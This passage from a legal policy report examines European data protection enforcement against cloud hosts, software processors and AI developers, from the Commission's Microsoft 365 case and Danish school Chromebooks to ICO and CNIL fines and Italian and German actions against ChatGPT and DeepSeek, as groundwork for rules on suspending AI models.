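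A Commission spokesman, Johannes Bahrke, warned that compliance would probably harm the Commission's mobile and integrated IT services and might affect other suppliers, as Brussels Signal's *EC accused of breaking own data protection rules again* (2024) reported. In May 2024 the Commission and Microsoft each asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. The Commission argued that its contract had specified the data and the instructions well enough, and both called the measures disproportionate, according to heise online's *Microsoft 365*. The customer and the host were both opposing the regulator, which is awkward for a law that relies on the customer to supervise the host. Both cases were still pending that December, according to Digital Watch's *EU reviews Microsoft 365 data compliance*.

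The parties changed the contract anyway. In December 2023, after the preliminary findings but before the decision, they shortened the list of purposes for which Microsoft could use data in its own business. The Commission filed a compliance report three days before the deadline, met the Supervisor's staff regularly over the following months, and submitted its final amendments on 3 July 2025. The Supervisor closed the case eight days later. *Closure of enforcement proceedings in the Commission's use of Microsoft 365* (Wiewiórowski, 2025) concluded that the Commission was "now in control of what happens" when it used the service.

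The amended contract specifies the types of data, the purposes of processing and the countries to which data may go. The Commission has taken measures to keep the data types and purposes fixed if Microsoft changes how the service works. If Microsoft receives a request to disclose data held in the European Economic Area, only EU or national law may now stop it from telling the Commission. Microsoft changed how it delivers the service, completed its EU Data Boundary (a programme for keeping customers' data in Europe) and promised to base more of the relevant staff and data centres in the EU.

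Although the order had demanded a suspension, some transfers to countries without an adequacy decision continued after the deadline. The Commission and Microsoft documented that these were limited and occasional, and Wiewiórowski accepted them under an exception for important reasons of public interest.

The closure covers only the provisions that the EDPS had examined. The Commission has offered the better terms to other EU bodies that buy under the same agreement, according to the EDPS's *European Commission brings use of Microsoft 365 into compliance* (2025). In February 2025 the EDPS closed investigations into EU bodies' use of other Microsoft and Amazon cloud services, though it may reopen them. Its annual report (EDPS, 2026) cites the pending litigation, limited resources and competing priorities.

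### The laptops in Helsingør

In 2019 a Danish father found his eight-year-old son's name and school on YouTube. A friend had borrowed the boy's school computer and posted a message there, according to The Local's *Danish municipalities failed to protect kids' data on school laptops* (2024). The school was in Helsingør (Elsinore), which gave its pupils Chromebook laptops, which are built around Google's software, and Google Workspace for Education, a package of online programs for schools.

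Denmark's regulator, Datatilsynet, criticised Helsingør municipality and ordered it to assess the risks. Datatilsynet found the assessment inadequate and, on 14 July 2022, immediately banned the municipality from processing personal data with Chromebooks and Google Workspace. EDPB's *The Danish DPA imposes a ban on the use of Google Workspace* (2022) lists the provisions infringed, including those on choosing a processor, assessing the impact on pupils and transferring data abroad.

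The Danish ban went further than anything the EDPS imposed on the Commission, but Datatilsynet suspended it. Between 8 September and 24 October 2022, the regulator instead ordered 53 municipalities to have their agreements with the processor changed. It had indicated in July that its reasoning would probably apply to other municipalities with the same arrangement. The municipalities' national association, KL, took up the case and sent the regulator extensive material on their behalf, according to DKNYT's *KL*.

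That material led to a different objection. On 30 January 2024, Datatilsynet (2024) concluded that the municipalities lacked a legal basis for some of the purposes for which they passed pupils' data to Google. They could let Google use the data to provide the teaching service, keep it secure, support communication and meet legal obligations, but not to improve Google's products, according to Digital Watch's *Danish DPA restricts schools from sending student data to Google*. A better-worded instruction would not have solved this, because a school can't authorise a use it has no right to allow.

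The municipalities had until 1 March to explain how they would comply and until 1 August to do it. They could stop passing on the data, get Google to stop using it for the forbidden purposes, or find a legal basis. Datatilsynet noted in the decision that anyone who ignores such an order faces a fine or up to six months in prison. The municipalities faced this penalty, but the change they needed had to come from Google. Without it, they might have had to stop using the laptops.

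Datatilsynet warned schools planning to move to Microsoft 365 that they would face a corresponding problem there, according to IAPP's *Denmark's DPA explains system migration concerns following Chromebook case* (2024). Suppliers to the Danish public sector wrote in *Vi skal finde en vej frem fra Chromebook-sagen* (2024), an open appeal for a way forward, that the decision would have far-reaching and unintended effects on public IT. They had a commercial interest in saying so, but the regulator's warning about Microsoft suggests that the problem did extend beyond Google.

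In June 2024 Google promised KL that it would stop collecting and using the pupils' data, which must mean for its own purposes, since the programs cannot run without any data. Datatilsynet accepted the solution, according to DKNYT's *Datatilsynet godkender Chromebook-løsning*, but still wanted clearer contract terms and for the municipalities to keep track of the processing whenever the contract changed.

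In January 2026 the regulator returned to the original purchases and expressed serious criticism of 51 municipalities, a formal rebuke that does not reinstate the ban. Lov&Data's *Nytt om personvern* (2026) summarises the regulator's position that a controller cannot lawfully buy and use a product that processes personal data if it cannot establish what processing the product does. If buyers followed this principle strictly, many would have to turn down standard cloud services whose hosts treat such details as trade secrets.

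### A duty to instruct without the power to do it

A controller has to give its processor instructions, but a standard cloud contract gives it few ways to do so. This is partly because thousands of customers share a host's machines and subcontractors, so the host cannot easily follow different instructions for each. The EDPS, like the European Data Protection Board, did not accept this as an excuse. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU body's data-deal decision highlighted*, lawyers at McCann FitzGerald observed that many organisations do not routinely put as much detail into their contracts as the EDPS required.

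Both hosts made concessions when a large customer, or many customers together, faced a regulator's deadline. The Commission negotiated as lead buyer for the EU institutions, and KL, the national association of municipalities, represented 53 municipalities. Helsingør had been under orders on its own since 2021, but the promise that settled the matter came only after KL stepped in. A small company with the same contract and order could probably do little except stop using the service.

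Regulatory pressure may not fully explain the Microsoft result. The adequacy decision for the United States removed one of the hardest problems with transfers, and Microsoft built the EU Data Boundary for its European customers generally. The order's effect is clearest in the terms written specifically for the Commission, and EDPS officials acknowledged Microsoft's efforts to meet requirements that stemmed from the EDPS decision. Those terms are available to EU bodies under the same agreement, but they do not automatically apply to a hospital or insurer that buys Microsoft 365 on standard terms.

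The Microsoft investigation took four years and two months, which limits what a law on suspending AI models could borrow from the process. Regulators could still order customers to improve their contracts in advance, for example by requiring an insurer to obtain a clause on who may suspend its model and how quickly.

### Should cloud hosts be joint controllers?

If customers can't control the host, the law could instead treat the host as sharing control. *Re-thinking the Allocation of Roles under the GDPR*, a legal article on cloud storage, argues for this. European regulators have classed cloud hosts as processors since 2012, mainly because the customer decides why to store the data and which service to use. The article objects that this neglects the second half of the definition of a controller, which concerns who determines the means of processing.

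On this view, the host decides on security measures, storage and deletion, subcontractors, and who can access the data, while its customer decides whose data to store and why. These decisions complement each other, which makes the host and customer joint controllers under the Board's own test. Customers also turn to the cloud to avoid managing computers, so the law makes them responsible for work they have paid to give up. Nobody may then take responsibility, because the host waits for instructions that the customer feels unable to give.

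The proposal would divide the duties according to each party's ability to carry them out. The host would be mainly responsible for security, subcontractors and transfers abroad, and the customer would handle the legal basis, the impact assessment and requests from data subjects. The division would vary with the service, since a host that supplies finished software controls far more than one that rents out bare machines. Slovenia's regulator took a similar view in June 2022, when it classed a cloud provider as a joint controller because the customer had no control over the technical measures, the choice of processors or the retention periods, and had given no real instructions.

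The main objection to making hosts joint controllers is that they would be responsible for decisions they do not make. A company that stores a hospital's encrypted files does not know which patients the files concern or whether the hospital should have collected the data. As a joint controller, it would need a legal basis for storing the files, and if a patient claimed compensation, it would have to prove that it bore no responsibility. The article concedes that joint control would raise hosts' compliance costs and that the data is processed for the customer's purposes.

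Its list of the host's decisions also mixes essential and non-essential means. Under the Board's distinction, retention periods and access to the data are essential, but detailed security measures are not. The argument is therefore much stronger against a host that sets its own deletion schedule and won't change it than against hosts in general. If customers cannot sensibly instruct a cloud company on its core business, as Microsoft argued in the Commission's case, it is harder to maintain that the company merely carries out their instructions.

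The EDPS took a narrower approach, treating Microsoft as a controller only where it pursued its own purposes or filled gaps that the Commission had left. This fits the facts better than giving every host the same label, and it requires no new reading of the law. It also avoids holding the host responsible for a customer's choices. But someone must examine the service closely enough to find out who decided what, which took the EDPS almost three years in Microsoft's case.

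Even if Microsoft had been a full joint controller, the EDPS could not have given it orders, because a national regulator would still have had to act. Joint control would not have changed who drafts the terms either, since a host that dictates its processing contract could dictate a joint-controller agreement too, much as Facebook did with its addendum for page owners. Direct supervision of hosts, which the EU now applies to some of banks' cloud suppliers, does not depend on the customer's bargaining power.

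## Fines on suppliers: Advanced, Capita and Mobius

The EDPS had no power to give Microsoft orders, but national regulators have begun to fine private processors directly. Four of these fines, two British and two French, were for failures that the processors were responsible for, regardless of what their customers had asked of them.

### Advanced and the missing login check

Advanced Computer Software supplies Britain's National Health Service (NHS) and care companies with software for patient records, care planning and staffing, and hosts the data they enter. On the evening of 2 August 2022 an intruder logged in to one of its products, Staffplan, with a valid username and password. Five and a half hours later the intruder probably used Zerologon, a flaw in Windows servers, to take over an administrator's account. Microsoft had published a fix two years earlier. The intruder copied about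 19 gigabytes of data and released ransomware early on 4 August. The stolen data concerned 79,404 people and included details of how to get into the homes of 890 of them.

The UK regulator, the ICO, fined Advanced £3,076,320 in March 2025. This was the ICO's first fine on a processor under the UK GDPR, although EU regulators had already fined processors, according to Clifford Chance's *ICO fines processor after inadequate security measures lead to widespread disruption* (2025).

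The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) identifies three failings at Advanced. The company did not regularly scan its health systems for known weaknesses, although it scanned its own corporate network. It installed security updates haphazardly and kept such poor records that it could not say whether it had fixed the Zerologon vulnerability on the affected server. Its Staffplan product lacked multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. The two products that had it held about 95% of the personal data, but the intruder entered through Staffplan and reached the whole health environment.

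Advanced had a working version of the second login check by spring 2021. It told the ICO that it had held the check back because it could not impose it without customers' approval and customers seemed unwilling. It said that many of their staff, such as part-time cleaners, had no suitable device. The ICO found no evidence from before the attack that customers had objected. It also did not accept that objections would have justified leaving out such a basic measure, or failing to recommend it. Advanced's standard contract gave customers security duties, but this did not reduce Advanced's own duty under Article 32.

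This is the reverse of the problem in the Microsoft case, where the customer could not give meaningful instructions. Here the supplier blamed its customers for never giving an instruction, but security is one area where a processor has to act without waiting for one.

When Advanced discovered the ransomware, it isolated its health systems and, as a precaution, switched off three products the ransomware had not directly affected. About 658 customers lost access to their records, for between 18 and 284 days depending on the product. Oxford Health, an NHS trust, was still without its main patient record system in late September. The ICO counted the isolation in Advanced's favour because it limited the damage, but it also treated the original failings as more serious because of the disruption to health services.

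### Capita's 58 hours

Capita runs pension administration, recruitment and other services for companies and public bodies. In October 2025 it agreed to pay £14 million, admitted liability and gave up its right to appeal, according to the ICO's *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025). The case gives an unusually exact record of how slowly Capita acted when it could have stopped the breach.

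At 07:52 on 22 March 2023 an employee's computer downloaded a malicious file. The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) to Capita gives the sequence from there:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 March, 08:00 | Detection software raises an alert of the second-highest severity |
| 22 March, about 08:50 | A further alert goes to the security team about a missed response target |
| 22 March, 12:21 | The intruder logs in with an administrator's account that has power over the network |
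| 24 March, 18:07 | Capita isolates the computer, 58 hours and 7 minutes after the first alert |
| 29 March, 17:26 | The intruder starts copying data out of the network |
| 31 March, from 00:22 | The intruder releases ransomware and resets passwords on 59,359 accounts |

By the time Capita isolated the computer, the intruder no longer needed it. The intruder eventually stole the records of 6,656,037 people. The ICO concluded that Capita would probably have prevented the theft if it had acted within its own one-hour target, or within four hours at the latest.

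Capita objected that its software had stopped the malicious process automatically. The ICO replied that the process had already run long enough to install the intruder's tools. A person had to isolate the computer, and Capita usually had one analyst on each shift, while the ICO considered three typical for a company of its size. Capita aimed to deal with 95% of such alerts within an hour, but from November 2022 it had handled fewer than 30% that quickly in every month. Its managers knew this and had approved money for improvements in January 2023.

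Capita also argued that the one-hour target was an internal ambition with no legal force. The ICO held that it could consider whether a company carries out its own security measures. It also compared the target with those of 16 similar services, whose promised response times ranged from 15 minutes to four hours and averaged just over one hour. Without such a comparison, a company could protect itself by setting an easier target.

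Capita's contracts would not have helped its customers much, because it told the ICO that it had no standard position on response times and that some contracts contained none at all. The duty to respond in reasonable time came from the UK GDPR, which doesn't specify a time, and the ICO acknowledged that no standard or guidance gives exact times either. The ICO could judge afterwards that 58 hours was too long, but a host deciding whether to stop a model would need to know the limit beforehand.

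### How the sums fell

The ICO fined two companies in the Capita group that relied on the same security team. The parent, Capita plc, paid £8 million as the controller of data on 213,887 people. Its subsidiary Capita Pension Solutions paid £6 million as a processor that held data on 5,741,544 people for 325 pension customers.

| | Advanced (processor) | Capita plc (controller) | Capita Pension Solutions (processor) |
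|---|---|---|---|
| Legal maximum | £8.7m | £96.9m | £48.4m |
| Share for seriousness | 65% | 40% | 65% |
| Adjustment for turnover | 80% | none | none |
| Starting point | £4.5m | £38.7m | £31.5m |
| After mitigating and aggravating factors | £3.8m | £32.9m | £25.2m |
| After check on proportionality | £3.8m | £11.5m | £8.8m |
| After settlement | £3.1m | £8m | £6m |

The ICO first proposed fining Advanced £6.09 million. It reduced the fine because it had no evidence of actual harm to individuals, only one division had broken the rules, and Advanced had responded well and reported the attack to the National Cyber Security Centre. Advanced then received a 20% discount for settling.

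Capita's reductions were much larger. The formula produced £58.1 million for the two companies together. The ICO said it cut this by 65% because it was punishing one group twice for the same facts, Capita earned thin profit margins, and Capita had admitted liability. Settlement then cut the remainder by almost a third.

Capita called it a "perverse outcome" that the maximum fine for the same security failure was 4% of turnover for a controller and 2% for a processor. The ICO answered that the higher maximum reflects the controller's fundamental responsibility, since the controller decides why and how to process the data. The subsidiary, as the processor, therefore paid less than its parent, although both had the same duty and the subsidiary held data on 27 times as many people. It would be hard to defend this difference as a measure of practical control.

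### Copies that suppliers kept or exposed

The French regulator, the CNIL, has also punished suppliers for omissions in their contracts and for what they did with customers' data. In 2021 health data on almost 500,000 people leaked from a server belonging to Dedalus Biologie, which sold software to medical laboratories. The CNIL fined the company €1.5 million in April 2022, according to Orrick's *French Data Protection Authority Fines Processor* (2022). The data on the server were unencrypted, anyone could reach its public area over the internet without logging in, and Dedalus had no procedure for monitoring security alerts there, according to *Administrative fine in the amount of 1.5 million euros*, a summary by Moldova's data protection authority, the NCPDP.

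Dedalus's standard terms and maintenance contracts also lacked the content that Article 28(3) requires. Cooley's *Breach of patients' data leads to heavy sanctions in France* concludes that a regulator can punish a processor for a missing data processing agreement, as well as for ignoring instructions. This precedent is useful for cases where the supplier writes the contract, as Microsoft largely did for the Commission. If a law required a clause on suspending a model, a regulator could hold the company that drafts the standard terms responsible for leaving it out.

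Mobius Solutions, an Israeli company that trades as Optimove, sorted users of the French music service Deezer into groups for personalised advertising. In April 2019 someone at Mobius copied the users' data out of the live system into another environment. The contract with Deezer ended on 1 December 2020 and Mobius should then have deleted all the data, but the copy remained until October 2023, according to PPC Land's *Deezer's marketing partner hit with €1 million in processor violations*. By then data on more than 46 million users had appeared on the dark web.

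On 11 December 2025 the CNIL fined Mobius €1 million for three breaches. According to CNIL's *Data breach* (2025), Mobius had kept the data, had used them without instructions to improve its own services, and had no record of its processing. Mobius said that three employees had copied the data without its knowledge, and that the copying could in any case count as performance of the contract. The CNIL held the company responsible for its employees and found no clause that allowed such use.

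Mobius had no office in the EU and disputed that the CNIL had any power over it. The CNIL reasoned that the GDPR applied because Mobius monitored the behaviour of people in the EU by analysing their listening habits. A regulator can thus fine a supplier abroad, though collecting the money may be harder.

The forgotten copy of Deezer's data is the closest parallel in these cases to a copy of a model's weights left with a host. A developer can end a host's licence and still not know whether one of the host's employees has put the weights on a test machine. Deezer's contract required deletion, but Deezer learned of the copy almost two years after the contract ended, when the data were already for sale.

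### When the customer is also to blame

On 5 December 2023, the Court of Justice ruled in *NVSC* (C-683/21), a Lithuanian case about a COVID-19 app. A public health authority had asked a company to develop the app, but never signed a contract or bought the app. The company released it anyway, and the regulator fined both. The Court held that the authority could be a controller even though it had handled no data itself, because it had taken part in deciding why and how the app would process data. The authority could have avoided being a controller by expressly objecting before the app became available to the public.

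The same ruling lets regulators fine controllers for their processors' acts, with three exceptions. A controller cannot be fined when the processor acts for its own purposes, breaches their arrangements, or processes data in a way the controller could not reasonably be thought to have agreed to. Deezer would probably not be liable for copying that Mobius did to improve its own product. It might still be liable for a failure of its own, for instance if it never checked that Mobius had deleted the data.

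*Deutsche Wohnen* (C-807/21) concerned a property company that the Berlin regulator had fined about €14.5 million for keeping tenants' data too long. A German court had stopped the case because German law required the regulator to trace the offence to a particular manager. The Court of Justice rejected that requirement and held that a company is liable for the acts of anyone acting for it in the course of its business, even if its management knew nothing. This is also why Mobius could not blame three employees. But a regulator may fine a company only if the company acted intentionally or negligently. A company meets that test if it could not have been unaware that its conduct infringed the GDPR, whether or not it actually realised this.

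A similar test of fault for suspending models would cover a host that ignored a warning, but it might also benefit a host that never looked for one. The Capita and Dedalus decisions offer a solution, since both regulators treated poor handling of alerts as a breach in itself.

Controllers can still fare much worse than their suppliers. In a Polish case from July 2025, fines over the exposure of McDonald's employees' data came to €3.89 million, mainly for poor oversight of a processor, while the processor paid €42,000, according to PPC Land. It is unclear how typical this is. Enforcement Tracker's database, which includes the entry *MOBIUS SOLUTIONS LTD*, covers 3,059 GDPR fines but lists controllers and processors in a single field. Summaries also confuse the two roles. The NCPDP, for example, calls Dedalus, a processor, the controller. Any count would have to be based on the decisions themselves.

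### Sharing a £10 million loss

Fines go to the state, so victims depend on Article 82 for compensation. Suppose a pension scheme hires an administrator to keep its records. Thieves steal the records and use them to defraud 20,000 members of £500 each, a total of £10 million. The administrator had ignored a security alert, and the scheme had told it to keep records that both should have deleted years before. A court finds that both infringements contributed to the whole loss and puts the administrator's share at 70% and the scheme's at 30%.

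The members can claim the full £10 million from either the administrator or the scheme. If the administrator pays, it recovers £3 million from the scheme. If the scheme pays, it recovers £7 million from the administrator.

The arrangement also moves the risk of insolvency away from the victims. If the administrator pays the members £10 million and the scheme has only £1 million left, the administrator recovers that and bears the other £9 million. Even a scheme with a 5% share would have to pay the members the full £10 million first if they chose to sue it. A contract that caps the administrator's liability at, say, £2 million would not reduce the members' claims, but it is less certain whether it would limit what the scheme can recover afterwards.

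In practice, few victims claim compensation. When the ICO fined Capita, it knew of one group claim with 3,973 claimants, about one for every 1,700 people whose records the intruder took. Claimants have to prove they suffered damage, and the ICO had found no evidence of significant material harm.

Joint liability raises a company's cost of continuing a service but does not reduce its cost of stopping. Customers who lose a service would normally claim under their contracts, and a host that stopped a model by mistake might owe them money even if nobody had been in danger. The £10 million example would need a second column for those claims before it could guide a decision on suspension.

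### What the fines changed

By the time the ICO fined them, both British companies had made the main repairs. Advanced put its costs for dealing with the attack at more than £21 million, about seven times the fine, and had hired new heads of security and technology. Capita had more than doubled its number of security analysts. It argued that it needed no further deterrent, and the ICO replied that the fine was meant to deter other organisations too. It is hard to tell whether others have improved their security as a result. Capita's fine was about 0.6% of the group's annual turnover and Advanced's was about 1%. The ICO issued both fines at least two and a half years after the attacks.

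The decisions made it harder for a supplier to excuse a failure by pointing to its customers' reluctance, a contract without response times, or employees who acted without permission. Regulators also showed that they were willing to punish slowness itself, by treating Capita's poor response to alerts as a separate infringement from the weak defences inside its network.

That is still some way from a duty to suspend a service. Capita failed to disconnect one of its own computers. Disconnecting it would have inconvenienced one employee, and no outside customer would have lost anything if the alert was false. None of the four companies was fined for refusing to switch off something that other organisations relied on, and none had defied an order to do so, which some American bills on AI would punish with fines. Advanced did cut off hundreds of customers, and the ICO approved, but the ransomware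 was already running by then. A host with a worrying report about a model would have to act on weaker evidence, and its decision would affect far more customers.

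## ChatGPT in Italy and DeepSeek

Data protection regulators can act much faster than they did against Capita or Microsoft. In spring 2023 Italy's regulator, the Garante, restricted OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT ten days after a data breach, long before it finished its investigation. In January 2025 the Garante used the same power against the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which replied that EU law did not apply to it.

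### Four weeks without ChatGPT

OpenAI, an American company, released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and began selling subscriptions the following February. On 20 March 2023 the service leaked data about users' conversations and subscribers' payments, according to the news agency AGI's *“Raccolta illecita di dati”, dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023).

On 30 March the Garante's president signed an order restricting OpenAI's processing of personal data about people in Italy, using the power to limit or ban processing under Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR. The president could act alone because the matter was urgent, and the authority ratified the order on 8 April, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) summarizes the reasons for the order: OpenAI seemed to have no legal basis for using people's data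 in training, ChatGPT gave inaccurate information about people, and OpenAI did not check users' ages although it offered the service only to those over 13.

The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, and OpenAI had 20 days to explain what it was doing to comply. It blocked users in Italy and offered to cooperate, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, which tracks media law. The Garante had forbidden a kind of processing without ordering a shutdown, and it left the method of compliance to OpenAI. But a chatbot can hardly answer without processing account details and whatever the user types, so blocking users was the obvious way to comply.

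The Garante addressed the order to OpenAI alone, as the company that had developed ChatGPT and operated it. ChatGPT ran on Microsoft's cloud, but the Garante did not need to involve the host because OpenAI controlled the accounts and could block one country by itself. The order also did not bind Microsoft as the provider of its own Bing chatbot, which was built on an OpenAI model. This was reasonable for a complaint about how OpenAI handled data. If the Garante had considered the model itself dangerous, it would have needed a second order to cover Bing.

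On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the restriction if OpenAI met certain conditions. By 30 April the company had to inform people properly about the use of their data, let users and non-users exercise their rights, and settle the legal basis for training, according to Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT*. It also had to run an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May. OpenAI reopened the service in Italy on 28 April, four weeks after the Garante announced the restriction.

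Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits the order with getting OpenAI to add a privacy notice, a way to opt out of training and an age check within weeks. It also argues that pressure from European regulators pushed OpenAI to establish itself in the EU. That claim is less certain because OpenAI set up its Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the order.

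### A fine in the wrong country

The Garante kept investigating after ChatGPT returned. In a decision dated 2 November 2024 and announced on 20 December, it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign on radio and television, in newspapers and online. It found that OpenAI had not reported the March 2023 breach to it, had not identified a legal basis for training before starting, had informed people poorly and had no system for checking ages. It also found that OpenAI had never run the media campaign the Garante had demanded in April 2023. The Garante had therefore let the service return and keep running with one of its demands unmet, and punished the omission a year and a half later.

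OpenAI sued, and in March 2025 the court in Rome suspended the fine on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision, ruling that the Garante had no longer been the competent regulator.

Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, a company that operates across the EU answers mainly to the regulator in the country of its main EU office. Ireland's regulator formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as that office on 15 February 2024, 20 days after the Garante had opened its penalty case. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations completed before the recognition, and it sent Ireland only the files on continuing ones. The court ruled that any unfinished case moves to the new lead regulator, because otherwise a regulator would have to decide whether a violation was completed or continuing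 before it knew whether it had authority over the case. Other national regulators had already passed their OpenAI files to Ireland.

PPC Land reports that the court never examined whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR. When the Garante received the ruling, it had not yet seen the reasons and left open whether it would appeal. The Cross-Border Data Forum described the annulled decision as Europe's only final decision on the period when generative AI reached the public.

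The ruling allows a developer to change regulators halfway through a case by opening an office. The Garante could perhaps still block ChatGPT with another emergency order, because Article 66 of the GDPR allows any regulator concerned to take urgent provisional measures on its own territory for up to three months. However, it could not decide the outcome of the case alone.

Ireland's regulator, which also oversees Meta and X, has mostly sought agreements. In June 2024 Meta agreed to pause its plans to train language models on adults' public posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta began the training in May 2025, with clearer notices, better ways to object and technical safeguards. In August 2024 the regulator asked the Irish High Court to stop X from using EU users' public posts to train the chatbot Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently. Regulators can therefore halt training on particular data,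 at least when the developer also owns the platform that the data come from and earns money in Europe.

### DeepSeek and the app stores

DeepSeek had much less to lose. It became famous in January 2025 for R1, a model it said could rival much larger American systems at a fraction of the cost. Users could reach R1 through a free app. DeepSeek had no office in the EU, so the one-stop-shop rule did not apply and any national regulator could act.

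When the Garante asked DeepSeek for information, the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January 2025, the Garante urgently restricted DeepSeek's processing of Italian users' data. DeepSeek's argument was weak because the GDPR covers companies outside the EU that offer services, even free ones, to people in it. The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) later pointed out that DeepSeek's app had a German-language description in the app stores and worked in German.

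Italy's order remained in force in March 2026, and the Cross-Border Data Forum considered DeepSeek effectively excluded from the Italian market. But removing an app from a store does not necessarily stop people from using it. When DeepSeek's app disappeared from Apple's South Korean store in February 2025, people who had already downloaded it could keep using it, Fortune (2025) reported. The Korean regulator could only advise them to be careful and not to enter personal information.

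Berlin's commissioner, Meike Kamp, first approached the developer. On 6 May 2025 her office asked DeepSeek to withdraw its apps from German app stores, stop sending users' data to China, or meet the legal conditions for such transfers. DeepSeek did none of these. Kamp decided against a fine because nobody could enforce it in China, according to The Edge Singapore.

On 27 June her office used Article 16 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, to notify Apple and Google that the app was illegal content. The office said that DeepSeek was breaching Article 46(1) of the GDPR, which requires safeguards for data sent to countries without an adequacy decision. Three other German state regulators had coordinated with Berlin on the notice. Under Article 16, platforms must examine a notice promptly but decide for themselves whether to remove anything.

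Google said in August, "We don't intend to remove the app", and Apple had still not answered, according to Pulse-Z's *Berlin pushes back*. Both had refused by the end of the year, according to the commissioner's annual report, BlnBDI's *Jahresbericht 2025*. The office planned to complain under Article 20, which means asking the same companies to reconsider. It could then go to a dispute settlement body under Article 21, but that body cannot impose a binding solution. Neither step appears to have led the stores to remove the app by early December 2026.

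The stores probably risked little by refusing. A notice can deprive a platform of the hosting exemption that Russmedia tried to rely on, but only if a diligent company could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. Deciding whether data are safe enough in China requires such an examination. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* questions whether Apple and Google should be judging GDPR disputes, and warns that an app could become illegal in one EU country and remain acceptable in another.

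That objection has force, but Berlin had no good alternative. The GDPR gives regulators power over controllers and processors, and the notice did not treat the stores as either. Kamp's office was therefore using a procedure open to any member of the public. Its annual report calls this a pragmatic approach to serious violations, which is a fair but incomplete description. The regulator could reach a company able to cut off new downloads, but it had no power to make that company act. The academy in Schleswig-Holstein was also easy to reach, but it received a binding order because it was a controller.

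OpenAI may have complied quickly because it was selling subscriptions in Italy and preparing an Irish base, while DeepSeek may have refused because it had no staff or property in the EU that a regulator could act against. Two cases cannot prove this explanation.

### The copies that stay available

Even a complete ban on DeepSeek's app would have left its model in use, because the company publishes the weights. By the end of January 2025, Microsoft and Amazon were both offering R1 on their own clouds. A German insurer could run the model in a Frankfurt data centre without sending anything to China, and Berlin's objection would no longer apply. This resolves the data protection problem, since the violation was about where the data went. But if the model's answers were dangerous, banning the app would not be enough, because every other host would still supply them.

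A 2026 American order covers more of these copies because it applies to customers. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin signed it in July, and the government published it on 20 October. It bars DeepSeek from civilian federal agencies. Agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they have, along with other companies' products developed with DeepSeek's technology, according to KIberblick's *USA verbannen DeepSeek aus allen Bundesbehörden* (2026). They can apply for exceptions or more time within 60 days. The order does not cover the Defense Department, the intelligence services or classified systems.

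The order rests on a 2018 law about the security of federal purchasing, so the government did not have to show that DeepSeek had broken any data protection rule. It is acting as a customer choosing its suppliers, and private companies can still use the model. Mehrotra (2026) reports in *The US has banned DeepSeek from federal agencies* that Beijing accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security.

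### When the training itself was unlawful

Data protection law could still apply to a copy in Frankfurt if the developer had trained the model unlawfully. The European Data Protection Board's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (December 2024) explains how. Ireland's regulator had requested the opinion while Meta's training plans were on hold.

According to the Board, a regulator may respond to unlawful training by fining the developer, temporarily restricting processing, or ordering the developer to erase the part of the training data that it used unlawfully. If erasing only that part is not possible, the regulator may order the developer to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both. Any measure must be proportionate, so regulators should consider the risk to the people concerned, the gravity of the breach, the amount of data, and whether the measure is technically and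 financially feasible. They may also consider whether the developer could repair the violation, for instance by retraining the model.

The consequences for another company that runs the model depend on whether the model still contains personal data. For example, a developer might train a model on posts from a patients' forum without a legal basis, and an insurer might then use it to sort claims. The Board would consider this model anonymous only if the chance of getting the patients' data out of it were insignificant, whether by direct extraction or through ordinary questions. The developer's assertion alone is not enough to establish this.

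If the model is anonymous, the insurer may run it. The GDPR still applies to the claims that the insurer feeds in, but the unlawful training does not make that processing unlawful. If the model does retain patients' data, the insurer needs to have checked that the developer did not train it unlawfully. The Board expects the insurer to consider where the data came from, such as whether it came from a data breach, and whether a regulator or court has found an infringement. Riskier uses require a more thorough check. A developer's declaration under the EU AI Act that its system complies with data protection law can count as evidence but is not conclusive.

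This duty falls on controllers. A host that only runs the model on the insurer's instructions would normally be a processor, so the opinion does not require it to check. A host that builds the model into its own product, and decides why and how that product uses personal data, would have to make the same check as the insurer.

An order to erase the developer's copy would not automatically cover the insurer's, because the Board tells regulators to assess each controller's processing separately. However, Article 19 of the GDPR requires a controller that erases data to notify everyone it gave the data to, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort, and the Board says this may apply between a developer and a company that deploys its model. An insurer that received such a notice could hardly claim not to know about the unlawful training, and would have to justify continuing to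 use the model or stop. This duty to notify is the closest thing in the GDPR to a model recall, and a law on suspension could make it faster by requiring developers to keep a list of everyone who holds a copy.

No such list can exist once the weights are public. The Berlin commissioner's annual report notes that if a developer can't remove one person's data from a language model by retraining it, removing the data may require deleting the entire model, along with every copy if the developer has published it. The office concludes that people's objections must take effect before training begins.

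## Claude Fable 5 on third-party clouds: the contracts

Anthropic does not publish the weights of its Claude models, so unlike DeepSeek, it can keep a list of copies. But customers can reach the same model through Amazon, Google, Microsoft or Anthropic itself, and who controls the machines, accounts and prompts depends on which provider they use. Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, is a useful example because Anthropic attached a safety condition to it that applied on every cloud.

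Fable 5 is the general version of a model that Anthropic also offers to a few vetted customers as Claude Mythos 5. Fable's extra safeguards pass harmful prompts on subjects such as cybersecurity and biology to an older model, Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 and 5.2 followed in the autumn under the same condition.

### Who runs the copy

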